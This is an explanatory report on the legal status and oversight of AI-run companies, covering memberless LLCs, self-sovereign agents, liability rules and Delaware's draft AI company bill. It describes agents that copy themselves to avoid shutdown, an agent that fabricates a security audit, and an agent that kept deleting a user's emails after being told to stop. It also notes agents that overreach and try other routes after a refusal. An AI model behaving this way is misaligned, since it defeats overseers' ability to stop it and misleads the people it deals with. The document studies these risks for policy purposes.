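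Matthew Scherer, Bayern's main critic, bases part of his argument in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer, 2018) on New York's definition of an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons". In his view, a company that loses its last member therefore stops being an LLC. Bayern replies that the definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the same law provides for periods without members. He adds that several states allow "shelf" companies, which a lawyer forms in advance and keeps until a client needs one, but he concedes that an empty company waiting for an owner differs from one that trades without an owner.

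If a court did apply the 90-day rule, the LLC would be dissolved and would continue only to wind up its business, collecting what it is owed and paying its debts. Bayern points out that winding up can take years. Software that kept taking new orders during that time would be exceeding the company's powers.

Scherer's broader objection is that the result is absurd and that judges would find a way to prevent it. Bayern answers with a hypothetical lawsuit. A robot's LLC buys a house for $350,000, and eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000, the neighbours discover that a robot runs the company. He can't see what legal wrong they have suffered or what a court should do with the house. This is a good answer, but nobody in his example is harmed. A customer defrauded by the robot would have a claim and a strong reason to challenge the founder's withdrawal.

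Bayern probably has the better argument on the text of the Uniform Act. But he relies on the wording of statutes, not on a court decision about a company run by software. He told Cambridge University Press that the technique already works, but that "everything is subject to dispute" in law.

#### Other routes to the same result

A founder worried about the 90-day rule could set up two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and withdraw from both. Each LLC would still have a member. Delaware stops a corporation from voting its own shares through a company it controls, but LLC laws generally have no such rule.

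Alternatively, the LLC could have members who can't change anything. Bayern (2019), writing on a University of Oxford law blog, imagines 1,000 strangers, each paid a small sum to join, under an agreement that requires 990 of them to approve any change. If the founder also paid 20 of them to vote no, at most 980 could approve one. Bayern asks whether such a company really differs from one with no members.

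The difference is small for a creditor, because limited liability would protect the 1,000 strangers anyway. A single owner who controls the company is more useful to a creditor, because a court can examine his conduct and may set aside his limited liability. A founder who withdrew would remain liable for having set the company up carelessly, but a claimant would have to find him.

Bayern's technique would need to work in only one state, because US courts decide a company's internal affairs, such as who its members are, under the law of the state where it was formed. That rule doesn't cover harm to outsiders, so a company formed in a permissive state would still face California's consumer laws when it sold to Californians. A memberless LLC would also struggle to do ordinary business if it honestly answered identity questions from the tax authority and its bank, and might have to operate entirely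 in crypto.

### Two views of what would follow

In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), LoPucki accepts Bayern's reading of the law and finds it alarming. His "algorithmic entities" are companies and other legal entities that no human controls. He expects them to do best in crime, where software has the greatest advantage over people because it is hard to catch and impossible to punish. One of his examples is a business that matches hired killers with customers and launders its fees through layers of shell companies. The company gives the software an identity under which it can trade without revealing that it is software.

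LoPucki also doubts that governments could stop this. Most US states don't know who controls the companies they register, so they can't tell which ones have no human controller. A company can move its registration elsewhere if one state changes its law. States also compete for registration fees, which discourages them from asking difficult questions.

His point about detection still holds, because in 2025 the federal government exempted US-formed companies from reporting their human owners. But he was too optimistic about AI's ability to run a business. He wrote that most commentators thought software as advanced as the programs that had beaten human champions at chess and Go could run a profitable company. Eight years later, a far more capable AI was losing money running a gift shop in San Francisco. A criminal business might have higher margins, but it would also need customers, suppliers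 and sound judgement.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay took a more hopeful view in *Science* in 2023. They argued that putting AI agents inside a legal entity could reduce bad behaviour, because courts would have a specific party to hold liable, and that developers should train agents to follow the law. The two positions are partly compatible, because the effect depends on the kind of company. A registered company with money, an address and a known human contact is easier to sue than a program operating without a legal entity, but an anonymous company with an empty account mainly helps whoever is using it to avoid liability.

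### Agents that nobody owns

An agent could also escape human control without having a company. Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as a persistent AI system that can plan and act online, and get and spend the resources it needs to keep running, without continuing human participation. It must also be able to adapt when conditions change, and to move or copy itself so that no single party can easily shut it down. This definition depends on what the software can do and doesn't require an LLC. A memberless LLC might run a simple program that stops when its server bill goes unpaid, which wouldn't meet the definition.

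Qu and colleagues describe four levels of AI agent. An agent at the first level uses tools but depends on a human sponsor for money and computing. At the second level, its expected revenue covers its costs, but its hosting provider can still shut it down. At the third, new copies appear faster than anyone can remove the old ones. At the fourth, the agent can also revise its own methods and code.

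The paper argues that the parts needed for such a system already exist and that combining them is a "near-term possibility", but it doesn't report building or testing one. It cites limited evidence that agents can earn money. One agent made about $200 in a week from more than 2,000 blog posts, and leading agents completed 2.5% of the freelance projects in a 2025 benchmark, though newer models have probably improved on that rate. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long in realistic conditions. They count Truth Terminal as a partial example, but its creator controlled its wallet.

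The legal consequences that Qu and colleagues describe are predictions. As an agent copies and changes itself, its behaviour may drift so far from the original design that a court can't trace a harmful act to a particular person. An agent that seeks revenue may also find that illegal work pays better. One response is to give the agent a limited legal personality, so that claimants could sue it and regulators could fine it or require it to carry insurance. Qu and colleagues warn that this could protect the people behind the agent from liability. They prefer to let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds, while anyone who materially helped to deploy it or profits from it remains liable.

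Freezing funds could be difficult, since nobody can disable a crypto wallet at the network level. But the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze tokens in a given wallet, and exchanges can refuse to convert them. Tracing payments may also lead to a person. Qu and colleagues expect the first such agents to share their income with a developer, because few people would build one for nothing.

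#### Who should own a lost or runaway agent

Fagan thinks ordinary property law can supply an owner when an AI forms a company on its own. In his main example, a company called Parent, Inc. tells its AI to generate profit. Without Parent's knowledge, the AI forms a second company, Orphan, Inc., and sells medical software based on ideas it found while working for Parent. Fagan doubts current law would let the AI form Orphan, so he assumes the law has changed.

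He would give Orphan to Parent under the doctrine of accession, which assigns a new thing to the owner of whatever it is closely connected with, as a calf belongs to the owner of the cow. Parent would then have a reason to invest in good AI, because it would keep the profits. He adds that courts could hold Parent strictly liable for the AI's acts, meaning without proof of fault, even if Parent couldn't have foreseen them. An accounting firm that Orphan had defrauded could then sue a defendant with money without having to prove what anyone knew.

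For agents that nobody can trace to a creator, Fagan suggests a rule of first possession, like the rule that a wild animal belongs to whoever catches it. An agent on a firm's private server would belong to that firm, and one on a public cloud would belong to the first person to break its encryption and take control. He notes that present law generally forbids this kind of hacking, so legislators would have to allow it. He fears that without an ownership rule, people would disown their agents to avoid tax while secretly collecting the profits.

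The rule that whoever first captures an agent owns it works best for agents worth owning. Nobody would race to capture an agent that owed its victims $10 million if they had to take on the debt. If the debt didn't transfer, the new owner would keep the agent's profits while its victims went unpaid. For malicious agents, Fagan proposes that a government or charity pay a bounty to whoever captures or destroys them first. That might stop the harm, but a legislature would also have to decide whether victims can claim the agent's money before its captor does.

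### Why a poor company takes too little care

A defendant is judgment-proof if it is too poor to pay the damages a court could award. The economist Steven Shavell analysed the consequences in a 1986 paper, *The Judgment Proof Problem*. Victims go unpaid, and the defendant has too little reason to prevent the harm.

Suppose a company has $100,000 and runs a 1% risk each year of causing $10 million in harm. The expected harm is 1% of $10 million, or $100,000 a year. But the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is 1% of $100,000, or $1,000.

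Now suppose the company could halve the risk by paying a person to check the agent's riskier decisions. Expected harm would fall by $50,000 a year. The company would gain only $500 of that, and almost all the rest would go to the people it might have harmed. If the checks cost $20,000 a year, they would prevent much more harm than they cost, but a company that cared only about its own balance wouldn't pay for them. If its owner had already withdrawn $90,000, the company would gain just $50.

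Human managers face the same calculation, but they may also worry about their reputations, their consciences or prison. An agent instructed only to maximise the bank balance has in effect been told to ignore those concerns. A more capable agent would make the problem worse, because it would be more likely to get the calculation right.

### Four remedies

Each of the usual remedies makes a particular party bear more of the $10 million. The table shows how much that party would save each year if the company halved the risk.

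| Rule | Who bears the loss | Yearly saving from halving the risk |
|---|---|---|
| No change | The company, up to $100,000 | $500 |
| Minimum capital of $1 million | The company, up to $1 million | $5,000 |
| Owner liability, if the owner has $2 million | The company and its owner, up to $2.1 million | $10,500 |
| Compulsory insurance for the full $10 million | The insurer | $50,000, which the company gets only if its premium falls with the risk |
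| Developer liability for whatever the company can't pay | The developer, for up to $9.9 million | $49,500 for the developer and $500 for the company |

A **minimum capital** requirement is simple, and a registrar or bank can check it. But to give the company the full incentive to prevent harm, the minimum would have to be $10 million. If tying up money costs 5% a year, that would cost $500,000 a year to guard against $100,000 of expected harm. A smaller minimum would help a little and deter some people who form companies by the dozen. The money also has to stay in the company or in a locked account, because a company that has it at registration may not have it when the harm occurs.

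**Insurance** covers the whole loss without tying up $10 million. A fair premium would be about $100,000 a year plus the insurer's costs, which this company might not be able to afford. That may be the right result, because a business that can't earn enough to cover the harm it is likely to do is probably not worth running. Pricing is the harder problem, because insurers have little history of claims against AI-run companies and a company can change its model in an afternoon. If the premium stayed the same whatever the company did, being careful wouldn't save the company even the $500. Policies also commonly exclude deliberate fraud, so the insurer and the accounting firm could argue over whether a sub-agent's actions count as deliberate.

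**Owner liability** works well when the owner is rich and controls the company. It does little if the owner is another company without assets, and nothing if the company is an LLC with no members. It could also deter passive investors, since few people would risk their homes to buy 1% of a start-up. Legislators could avoid this by holding liable only the owners who can direct or stop the agent, though some owners would then arrange not to have that power.

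**Developer liability** falls on the party that can improve the agent for everyone. Suppose 1,000 companies like this one used the same model. A change to the model that halved the risk would save its developer $49.5 million a year, so the developer would have good reason to spend $5 million on it. No single company would have a reason to pay for it. But the developer can't see everything a customer's agents do, and its liability would leave the customer with the same $500 incentive as before. Unless the developer could monitor its customers, it would probably charge careful and careless ones the same higher price. The rule is also hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and alter.

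Compulsory insurance seems the best of these options for most AI-run companies that could do serious harm, with premiums that depend on the company's controls and personal liability for anyone who deploys an agent without insurance. Personal liability matters because the worst companies won't buy insurance. A self-sovereign agent or an anonymous LLC could ignore any rule about capital or insurance, and its victims would have to seek compensation from whoever had launched it, profited from it or knowingly kept it supplied with computing power.

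## Delaware's draft law for companies managed by an AI

Delaware may become the first US state with a form of company that must be managed by an AI agent. *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (Delaware General Assembly, draft bill dated 2 June 2026) would create the Artificial Intelligence Company (AIC) and let selected firms test it for a limited time in a regulatory sandbox, a supervised programme with relaxed rules. The owner of an AIC would get somewhat stronger protection from the company's debts than the owner of an ordinary LLC. In return, the owner would have to keep the company funded, and the law would make the company easier to sue for what its software did.

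The draft comes from a subcommittee of the Delaware Artificial Intelligence Commission (2025), which studies AI policy for the state. It bears the General Assembly's name, but legislators have not voted on it. According to Delaware News, a 2025 resolution directed the commission to write a bill by January 2026, so the draft was about five months late.

### Two chapters and one expiry date

Chapter 80 of the draft sets up the sandbox and the rules for who may enter it. Chapter 81 is a company law, with rules on forming, owning, managing and closing an AIC. It gives an AIC "perpetual duration", but one of its first clauses makes the chapter subject to chapter 80 "in all respects", so nobody could form an AIC outside the sandbox.

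Both chapters would be put into practice within six months of enactment. The sandbox would then run for 30 months. Each test could last up to 24 months, so a firm that wanted the full period would have to register in the sandbox's first six months. The Act would expire 36 months after enactment unless the legislature extended it.

Legislators might not see the sandbox's final report until six months after the law expires. The committee that oversees the sandbox has up to six months after the last test to publish the report. If the sandbox opens as late as the draft allows, the last test could run until the law expires.

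### Whether a human can own an AIC

An AIC has exactly one member. Chapter 81 defines a member as an individual or a Delaware corporation, limited partnership, statutory trust or LLC, and it provides for the member's death. WHYY's *‘Not putting brakes on’* likewise describes the member as "a person or an entity", and the law firm Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026) reports that it could be a company or a human.

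Chapter 80 is stricter. Only entities organised under Delaware law can apply, the definition of an entity excludes individuals, and the successful applicant becomes the AIC's sole member. Because chapter 80 prevails, the member of every AIC in the sandbox would have to be a Delaware company or trust. Chapter 81 probably mentions individuals in anticipation of a permanent law after the trial.

A person could still own the company that owns the AIC, and could form that company in a day. In practice, the rule puts a second layer of limited liability between the person and the AIC's debts. Unlike an ordinary Delaware LLC's certificate of formation, an AIC's must name its member, but anyone who looked it up would find the name of another company.

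At least one human must still be reachable. The applicant must name an individual as its point of contact with the committee, and the AIC's registered agent must hold contact details for an individual who represents the member. The registered agent must serve more than 50 ordinary companies and have a staffed office in Delaware, so a firm set up only to represent AICs would not qualify.

The draft also blocks Bayern's company without members, at least for the AIC itself. An AIC that loses its member dissolves, and one AIC can't be the member of another. Somebody could try to make a memberless LLC the AIC's member, but would first need approval from a committee that asks about its key personnel.

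### Applying to the sandbox

Suppose a Delaware LLC wants an AI agent to run a business that rents its spare warehouse space to other firms. In its application, the LLC would explain how this would benefit the public, how state law would regulate it without the sandbox, and what risks it would create for customers and everyone else. For example, a customer's goods might go missing, or the agent might accept chemicals that endanger the neighbours. The LLC would also disclose any convictions, civil judgments and official investigations involving itself or its key personnel, and list every law or licence requirement from which it wanted an exemption.

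The firm would need plans for closing the business when the test ends, if it decides to stop early, and if it is ordered to stop. The plan for a forced closure has to describe emergency measures for halting the agent and explain how the firm would meet or transfer its obligations. In this case, somebody would have to keep the warehouse open until customers had collected their goods.

The firm must also prove that both it and the planned AIC have adequate capital. Finally, it must swear that it has the "technical and operational ability to terminate" its agent. The draft doesn't require the firm to demonstrate this ability.

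The Secretary of State, or someone the Secretary picks, would administer the sandbox. The administrator has ten business days to check the application, consult the agencies that regulate the business and make a recommendation. An agency can veto an exemption from any rule it enforces. The committee must then decide within 30 days of the filing date, although it can take another 30 days, or up to 60 if the applicant agrees.

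The committee has ten voting members. Four sit because of their office: the Secretary of State, the Attorney General, the Chief Justice and the chair of the AI Commission. The governor appoints two lawyers and two people with experience in AI, and the Secretary of State appoints two more. Approval takes six votes. Since Delaware's governor also appoints the Secretary of State, the governor's administration would in effect fill seven seats.

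The committee can admit the warehouse firm only if it finds that the firm understands its innovation and has a good enough plan to test, monitor and end it while protecting customers if the test fails. The draft doesn't require the committee to weigh the public benefit against the risk to the neighbours, although the form has questions about both. A rejected applicant cannot appeal.

### Trading, reporting and closing

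Once admitted, the firm forms its AIC and receives a registration number. The AIC may test its business only with counterparties, which the draft defines as entities. It could rent space to a plumbing company but not to a self-employed plumber who had never formed an entity. Andon Market, which sells to passers-by, could not take part as an AIC. In Delaware Public Media's *Congressional oversight committee questions Delaware's work on Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2026), State Representative Krista Griffith, who sits on the subcommittee, pointed to the draft's consumer protections. Excluding consumers protects them as customers but doesn't protect people who live next to the AIC's warehouse.

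Before dealing with a counterparty, the AIC must disclose:

- its member's name, contact details and registration number
- that the member and the AIC have legal protection from some claims
- that Delaware does not endorse the business, and that the test will end on a stated date or sooner
- where to complain
- that any dispute over the transaction must go to Delaware's Court of Chancery, a business court that sits without a jury.

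This list omits two things a supplier would want to know. According to Fasken's summary, the AIC tells counterparties that they are dealing with an autonomous entity, but the June text doesn't expressly require this. The company's name must contain "AIC" or the full phrase, which is a strong hint to anyone who knows what it means. The AIC also doesn't have to reveal how much money it holds, so the supplier would learn that the owner is protected but not whether the company can pay. The committee could add both disclosures.

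During the test, the firm must report failures and security breaches and hand over records on request. It must also report "adverse events" and send in periodic reports, but the draft leaves the details of both to the committee. The firm must keep its records for two years after the test.

The administrator can suspend a firm immediately and order its AIC to dissolve. It needs only reasonable grounds to believe that the firm has broken the law or gone beyond its approved business, or is about to do either. Harm to the interests of the state or its residents is another ground. The firm can appeal to the committee but not to a court.

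A dissolved AIC must pay its debts before its member receives anything. It can give known claimants a deadline of at least 120 days to submit claims. It can also publish a newspaper notice that bars most other claims after three years.

### What the agent may do

The draft defines an AI agent as software that perceives its environment, makes autonomous decisions and acts towards specific, predetermined goals "without routine human supervision or intervention". That corresponds to the top level of Bohnsack and de Wet's scale. The definition might exclude an agent under routine human control, as in the second phase of Project Vend, where a human confirmed every purchase. If the committee imposed such a condition on an AIC, the company might no longer have a qualifying manager.

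The agent manages the business, signs contracts for the company and can even decide to pay profits to the member. It needn't have a human's approval for any of this, but it has to keep to several limits:

- The company may act only within its statement of purpose, a reasonably detailed description of its business on the public register.
- Any lawful purpose is allowed except banking.
- The agent must record every action it takes in a signed record. (Whether anyone can rely on such logs is a matter for the section on supervision.)
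- No payment to the member may leave the company with too little capital.
- If the company loses its agent, the member must run it and appoint another within 30 days.

Under Delaware's draft law, the company owns the assets, and only the member may sue in the company's name to enforce its rights. If a customer seemed to owe the company money, the AI agent would have to ask the member to sue. WHYY's *U.S. House Oversight Committee questions Delaware’s lack of transparency on AI-run companies* instead describes the agent itself as able to own assets and file lawsuits.

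The member owes the AIC duties of loyalty and care, but because of this last rule, only the member itself can sue on the AIC's behalf if it breaks them. The duties might matter only after a court appoints a receiver to take over the company.

The private operating agreement must summarise the agent's structure, abilities and training. The member may change any of these without amending the agreement as long as the summary remains correct. If the summary said only "a commercial language model", the member could replace an honest model with one that lies to suppliers, without having to update anything or tell them.

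### What the AI is presumed to know and intend

The most original clauses in the draft would make fraud easier to prove in cases like the accounting firm's, where a supplier's sales agent invented a security audit. The draft treats an AI agent as the company's legal agent instead of a tool. It also presumes that both the agent and the company know any fact that the agent "possesses, retains, or can derive" from its structure, abilities and training. If the agent's records contained no audit, the company could not easily claim that it didn't know the audit was invented.

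The law would also presume that the agent intended its acts and the consequences that an ordinarily prudent person would have foreseen. Such a person would have foreseen that a customer might rely on a false claim about security and then lose data, so the accounting firm would have a much better case than it has today.

These presumptions may go too far. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, and a court could presume that the company knew about an obscure patent just because the model could in principle derive it. The company could normally offer evidence against a presumption, but the draft doesn't specify what evidence would be enough.

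They may also not go far enough, because the draft assumes that a single agent manages the company. The presumption of intent covers what the agent does itself or directs "another person" to do, but the draft counts an AI agent as a person only when it is the manager, so the presumption doesn't clearly cover sub-agents. A claimant could argue that the lead agent and its sub-agents are a single software system, in which case the court would treat the company as knowing everything in any of their logs. That reading would solve the problem of the soda buyer whose negotiating agent repeated a false price from a careless summary. If the court looked only at the lead agent, a company could weaken a claim by dividing the work among sub-agents.

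The presumptions apply to the agent and the company but not to the member. They help an injured party win a judgment against the AIC, but the party can collect only as much as the AIC can pay.

### What the owner can lose

An AIC has adequate capital if it meets five conditions. It must be able to stay in business, have enough capital for its type of business, and pay its debts when they fall due. Its total assets must exceed its liabilities, including possible future ones, by more than a minimum amount, and it must hold at least that amount in cash or very safe short-term securities. The Secretary of State sets the minimum, and the draft gives no figure or method for choosing one. If the minimum were $100,000 and the warehouse company owed $40,000, it would need more than $140,000 in assets, including at least $100,000 in cash or those securities.

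Suppose the agent accepts a shipment of damaged batteries, and a fire destroys $2 million of customers' goods. As in an ordinary LLC, the member is not liable for the company's debts merely because it is the member. The draft law adds a further protection. If the AIC had adequate capital when it accepted the batteries, claimants can't hold the member liable by arguing that the AIC was the member's instrument or agent.

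The member loses this protection in several situations:

- The AIC had too little capital at the time. A court could decide that $100,000 was not enough for a business that stores batteries, so the protection is least certain for the most dangerous businesses.
- The member used the AIC for fraud or a "willful violation of law". The draft defines this generously, since it is enough that whoever broke the law should have known that the law prohibited such conduct. But the member must have *used* the AIC for this purpose, and an owner whose agent commits fraud on its own initiative could deny that.
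- The member let the AIC do business that it knew, or should have known, was outside the statement of purpose.

Claimants can also sue the member for its own conduct, because the draft preserves liability under other laws. If the warehouse firm had ignored warnings that its agent couldn't recognise dangerous goods, the owner of the burnt stock could sue the firm directly for negligence.

Another clause might defeat the member's limited liability altogether. The member "must make additional capital contributions as necessary" to keep the AIC adequately capitalised, and a creditor may enforce this duty. After the fire, the company's liabilities would exceed its assets by nearly $2 million. Read literally, the clause would oblige the member to make up that difference and contribute the minimum amount as well.

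The member would argue that the same chapter makes the company alone liable for its debts. After dissolution, the chapter also limits what late claimants can recover from the member to the assets the member received. A court might therefore limit the duty to ordinary trading losses. The drafters should settle this before any vote, because it determines how severe the bill is. The two readings differ by $2 million in this example.

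Even the severe reading would help only if the member had money. An applicant must prove it is adequately capitalised when it applies, but chapter 81 doesn't require it to stay that way. Liability insurance, which would avoid the problem of a company too poor to pay, is optional. The AIC must also reimburse its member for many of the claims the member faces in that role, so the member could be competing with the owners of the burnt goods for the same $100,000.

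### Companies governed by blockchain code

Several states have already adapted company law to software simpler than AI agents. In 2018 Vermont let LLCs put some or all of their governance on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. In 2021 Wyoming created a type of LLC for decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs). The members of a DAO usually vote with crypto tokens, and programs called smart contracts carry out the results. Tennessee and Utah later passed their own DAO laws.

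| | Ordinary Delaware LLC | Wyoming DAO LLC | Delaware's proposed AIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | One or more members | One or more members, often token holders | One member, a Delaware entity during the trial |
| Who decides | The members or a manager | The members, with the help of smart contracts | An AI agent |
| State approval | Routine filing | Routine filing | A committee vote |
| Minimum capital | None | None | An amount set by the Secretary of State |
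| Owners' duties to the company | Depend on the agreement | Little more than good faith, unless the agreement adds some | Loyalty and care |
| Duration of the law | Permanent | Permanent | Three years unless extended |

A typical smart contract follows fixed rules that members can read in advance. If the rules release a payment after 60% of the tokens vote for it, nobody needs to ask what the program knew or intended. An AI agent decides case by case and can fabricate an audit, so Delaware's drafters needed presumptions that Wyoming's did not. Wyoming's original law shared one of Delaware's concerns, since it allowed a company managed purely by code only if somebody could update the code.

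### The case for the AIC

Supporters start from the claim that agents will run businesses whether or not the law provides for them. Their most prominent statement is a Fortune article, *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). John Nay founded Norm Ai, which encodes law and regulation into AI systems, and co-wrote the 2023 *Science* paper on putting agents inside legal entities. Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez is Delaware's Secretary of State. They argued that a company form makes an agent's conduct traceable and creates "a defined target" for damages. They also noted that the modern corporation and the public benefit corporation were controversial when they were new and later became common.

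They are right that agents are already running businesses, but this weakens the argument for a new form. An ordinary company owns Andon Market, and an injured customer can already sue that company. The AIC adds the presumptions about knowledge and intent, the capital rules and the records. A legislature could impose all of these on any company that lets an AI agent make its decisions, without giving the owners more protection.

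Another argument is that the state should watch agents at work before it writes permanent rules. Patrick Callahan, who chairs the subcommittee, said at an AI Commission meeting that a sandbox lets regulators test and observe agents in a controlled environment, with the public involved from the start, Government Technology reported. This seems the best reason for a trial, since so little is known about how often agents go wrong in ordinary trade. But the sample may be unusual, because an ordinary LLC costs less to run, needs no committee's permission and can sell to anyone. Firms that chose an AIC would mostly be those that wanted an exemption or the extra protection.

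Supporters also worry about competition. TechRadar's *This US state wants to let AI set up and run* reports a common belief that such companies will form overseas if no US state acts quickly. It also quotes the investor Mark Cuban, who advised governors seeking revenue that "First to market makes a killing". Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a centre for corporate governance at the University of Delaware, told WHYY that the state would be "irresponsible to ignore this", given how many companies form there. The fear of offshore formation is less convincing, because someone who goes abroad to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to return for a legal form that requires capital and a log of every action.

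### Objections and the clauses that bear on them

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, called the idea "a solution in search of a problem" and worried about "outsourcing liability", WHYY reports. Patibanda-Sanchez replied that the state is trying to define who is liable, not to shield anyone from liability. The draft partly supports her, because it makes the company's liability clearer, but it also bars two of the arguments a claimant might use to hold the owner liable.

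Andrew Baker, a law professor at the University of California, thought the likely result was an "overly generous liability shield" without a well-developed reason for it, according to TechRadar. He acknowledged that Delaware might be trying to give businesses legal certainty. The draft does that badly, because an owner can't know in advance whether a court will find the AIC's capital sufficient, or how much the duty to add capital could cost. If that duty applies as written, Baker's objection fails. If it doesn't, the owner's protection depends heavily on a minimum that the Secretary of State has yet to choose, and a low minimum would give the company little reason to prevent a large loss.

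State Representative Frank Burns, a Democrat, told Delaware Public Media that protecting owners would "encourage riskier models to be used". He pointed out that the subcommittee had done much of its work before a series of security breaches by AI agents became public. The draft requires a plan for protecting customers' data and emergency measures for stopping the agent, but it has no specific rule to prevent an agent from attacking another firm's systems. Griffith replied that the subcommittee had spent a lot of time on protecting Delawareans from harm. She mentioned logs that an attorney reviews, but the June text contains no such review, so she may have meant a later version.

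Burns sees the AIC as a way to bring in more money from company registrations. The sandbox itself would raise little, because an AIC pays $1,000 a year in tax and a hundred of them would bring in only $100,000. Larger sums would come later, if the trial led to a permanent form that thousands of companies chose.

Christopher Bruner, of the University of Georgia School of Law, objected that there is "no overarching regulatory plan" for dealing with the harm such companies might do. He also said that nobody knows whether the gatekeepers would turn away hazardous businesses. The draft gives them the power to do so and a lot of information to help them decide. But it leaves officials to set the minimum capital, write the reporting rules and define an adverse event later, and the committee can write its rules without following the procedures that state agencies normally must.

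The draft's secrecy is harder to defend. Applications, reports and most other records in the sandbox would be exempt from Delaware's public records law. The committee may publish interim results and must publish a final report, but journalists and outside researchers could not check either against the underlying records. The public involvement that Callahan promised would therefore consist mainly of reading a report after the tests were over. Confidentiality may encourage firms to report embarrassing failures, and the administrator could share records with other agencies and prosecutors. A better compromise would be to publish every serious incident and every exemption, with the firms' trade secrets removed.

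The lack of court review also affects people other than applicants. If a neighbour thought the committee had been reckless to admit the warehouse business, they could sue the company after a fire but would have no obvious way to challenge the committee's decision beforehand.

### Norm Ai and the authors of the draft

Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez announced that Norm Ai was leading a public-private partnership to develop the framework for industry's involvement with AICs. The terms of the partnership are unclear. The Department of State declined to tell WHYY whether it was paying the company or what written agreements existed. Delaware Public Media later found that the state had paid Nomos AI Inc, Norm Ai's legal name, $10,000 for consulting in September. Nay is not a member of the subcommittee, and Griffith described the subcommittee's work as separate from the Secretary of State's search for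 partners.

The payment is small, but Norm Ai's commercial interest could be much larger. Fasken writes that a central requirement of the sandbox is that each AIC must have guardrails encoded in it before it starts work. The June draft doesn't require this, though the committee could add the requirement by rule. If it did, Norm Ai, which sells software for encoding legal rules, would have helped to shape a programme whose participants need that kind of software.

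Callahan started an AI consulting business, Keel3, in 2025, and his partner in it, Allan Kyle, sits on the same subcommittee. John Mark Zeberkiewicz of Richards, Layton & Finger, a Delaware law firm, drafted the bill. The firm told WHYY that practising lawyers have always helped write the state's company statutes, and that the General Assembly makes the decisions. None of this is evidence of wrongdoing, and a state that wants a workable law on AI needs advice from people who understand the technology. But the draft has no conflict-of-interest rule for the committee, which would have to rely on the state's general ethics law.

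### The congressional inquiry

On 26 October 2026, James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chairs the US House oversight committee, announced an investigation of the proposal, according to Targeted News Service. In a letter to Governor Matt Meyer, he raised the concern that AICs could protect "powerful AI companies and their investors" from responsibility for reckless acts. He also warned of regulatory capture, in which hidden interests use a state's AI rules to shut out competitors. He asked to receive, by 9 November, documents and communications going back to 1 January 2025, including conversations with consultants and "internal AI chat logs". *« Aucun humain aux commandes »*, a French account of the letter, reports that he was also uneasy about Zeberkiewicz's role because the lawyer had once represented Facebook, and that he hinted at federal legislation to limit what states can do.

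The draft addresses Comer's concern about developers' liability better than his concern about capture. It protects only the member, so a developer that merely supplied the model would get no protection. A developer that owned the AIC through a Delaware subsidiary would still be liable for its own recklessness, and probably for a defective product. Capture is a more serious risk, because the governor's administration would fill most of the committee's seats and the records would be confidential.

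Meyer remarked that the letter had arrived five days before an election and told Delaware Public Media that the state would wait for "the political winds" to die down. The deadline has passed, and as of December no reply from Delaware appears to be public. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026) reports that Democrats won the midterm elections and take control of the House on 3 January 2027. Comer will then lose the power to insist on a reply, and the new majority could continue the inquiry or drop it. Burns, a Democrat, said that concerns about AI are not partisan and warned that a federal takeover of company law could "kill" Delaware's registration business.

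### Where the bill stands in December 2026

The draft is still not law, and at the end of October it had not reached the governor or the legislature. Griffith said that the full AI Commission had questions about it. The heading on the June text assigns it to the 153rd General Assembly. That assembly's session ended on 1 July, according to Delaware Public Media's *Delaware lawmakers mull state response to AI at national legislator conference* (2026), so a sponsor would have to introduce the draft as a new bill after legislators return in January 2027.

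Because the bill imposes a tax and fees, it needs votes from three-fifths of all elected members in each chamber, or 25 of 41 representatives and 13 of 21 senators. If it passed in the spring and the state used the full six months to prepare, the first AIC could open in late 2027.

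## Supervising an AI-run company

Delaware's draft bill isn't law, so for now an AI-run company is an ordinary company. Supervising it depends on powers that its owner, its bank and a few others already have, and most of these parties see only part of what the company does.

### Who can see it and who can stop it

| Overseer | What it can see | What it can stop | What it is likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
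| Owner | Everything the company records, if he controls the accounts | The whole business, by withdrawing payment rights, passwords and computing | Whatever he has no time to read |
| Bank | Payments, balances and the customer's identity | Payments from its own accounts | The reason for a payment, and anything in a crypto wallet |
| Registrar | Filed papers and fees | The company's legal existence, in some cases | What the company does from day to day |
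| Investor | Whatever its contract entitles it to see | Usually nothing, unless the contract gives it a right | Events between reports |
| Model provider | Requests to its model and the model's answers | Access to that model | Work done on other models, and the effect on outsiders |
| Regulator | Complaints, and records it can demand | Unlawful business, through orders, fines or the courts | Harm that nobody reports |

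The owner is usually the only one who can stop everything at once. A US state can dissolve a company that doesn't pay its fees or has no registered agent, but its software would keep sending emails. A bank can block payments quickly, which probably makes it the most useful outsider, but it can't tell whether a $900 payment to a supplier followed an honest order. If a model provider closes the company's account, the agent stops only until somebody connects it to another model.

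An agent that runs on its owner's computer, using a downloaded model, has no provider watching it. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest filling this gap with reports from whoever deals with such agents, including other agents. The reporting system would need to filter out false reports. When they wrote, existing schemes took reports only from people, and neither governments nor industry had committed to responding to reports.

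### A written scope and a named person

The first measure is a document that states what the company is for, because an auditor needs something to compare the agents' actions with. Suppose the company that sells the receipts add-on has grown and now makes 1,000 payments a day, mostly refunds, commissions and advertising bills. The document might allow the agents to sell the add-on, answer customers, and buy advertising and computing, but forbid them to borrow money, hire people or sell customers' data.

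The owner then has to turn the instructions into permissions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. A rule against borrowing is much more reliable if the agents have no login for any lender.

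In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners described agents that did more than they were asked while staying within their permissions. For example, an agent that may email customers could write to all of them about a new feature when the owner only wanted it to answer one complaint. Agents also tend to try another way after a refusal. The scope should therefore describe the agent's tasks as well as its tools.

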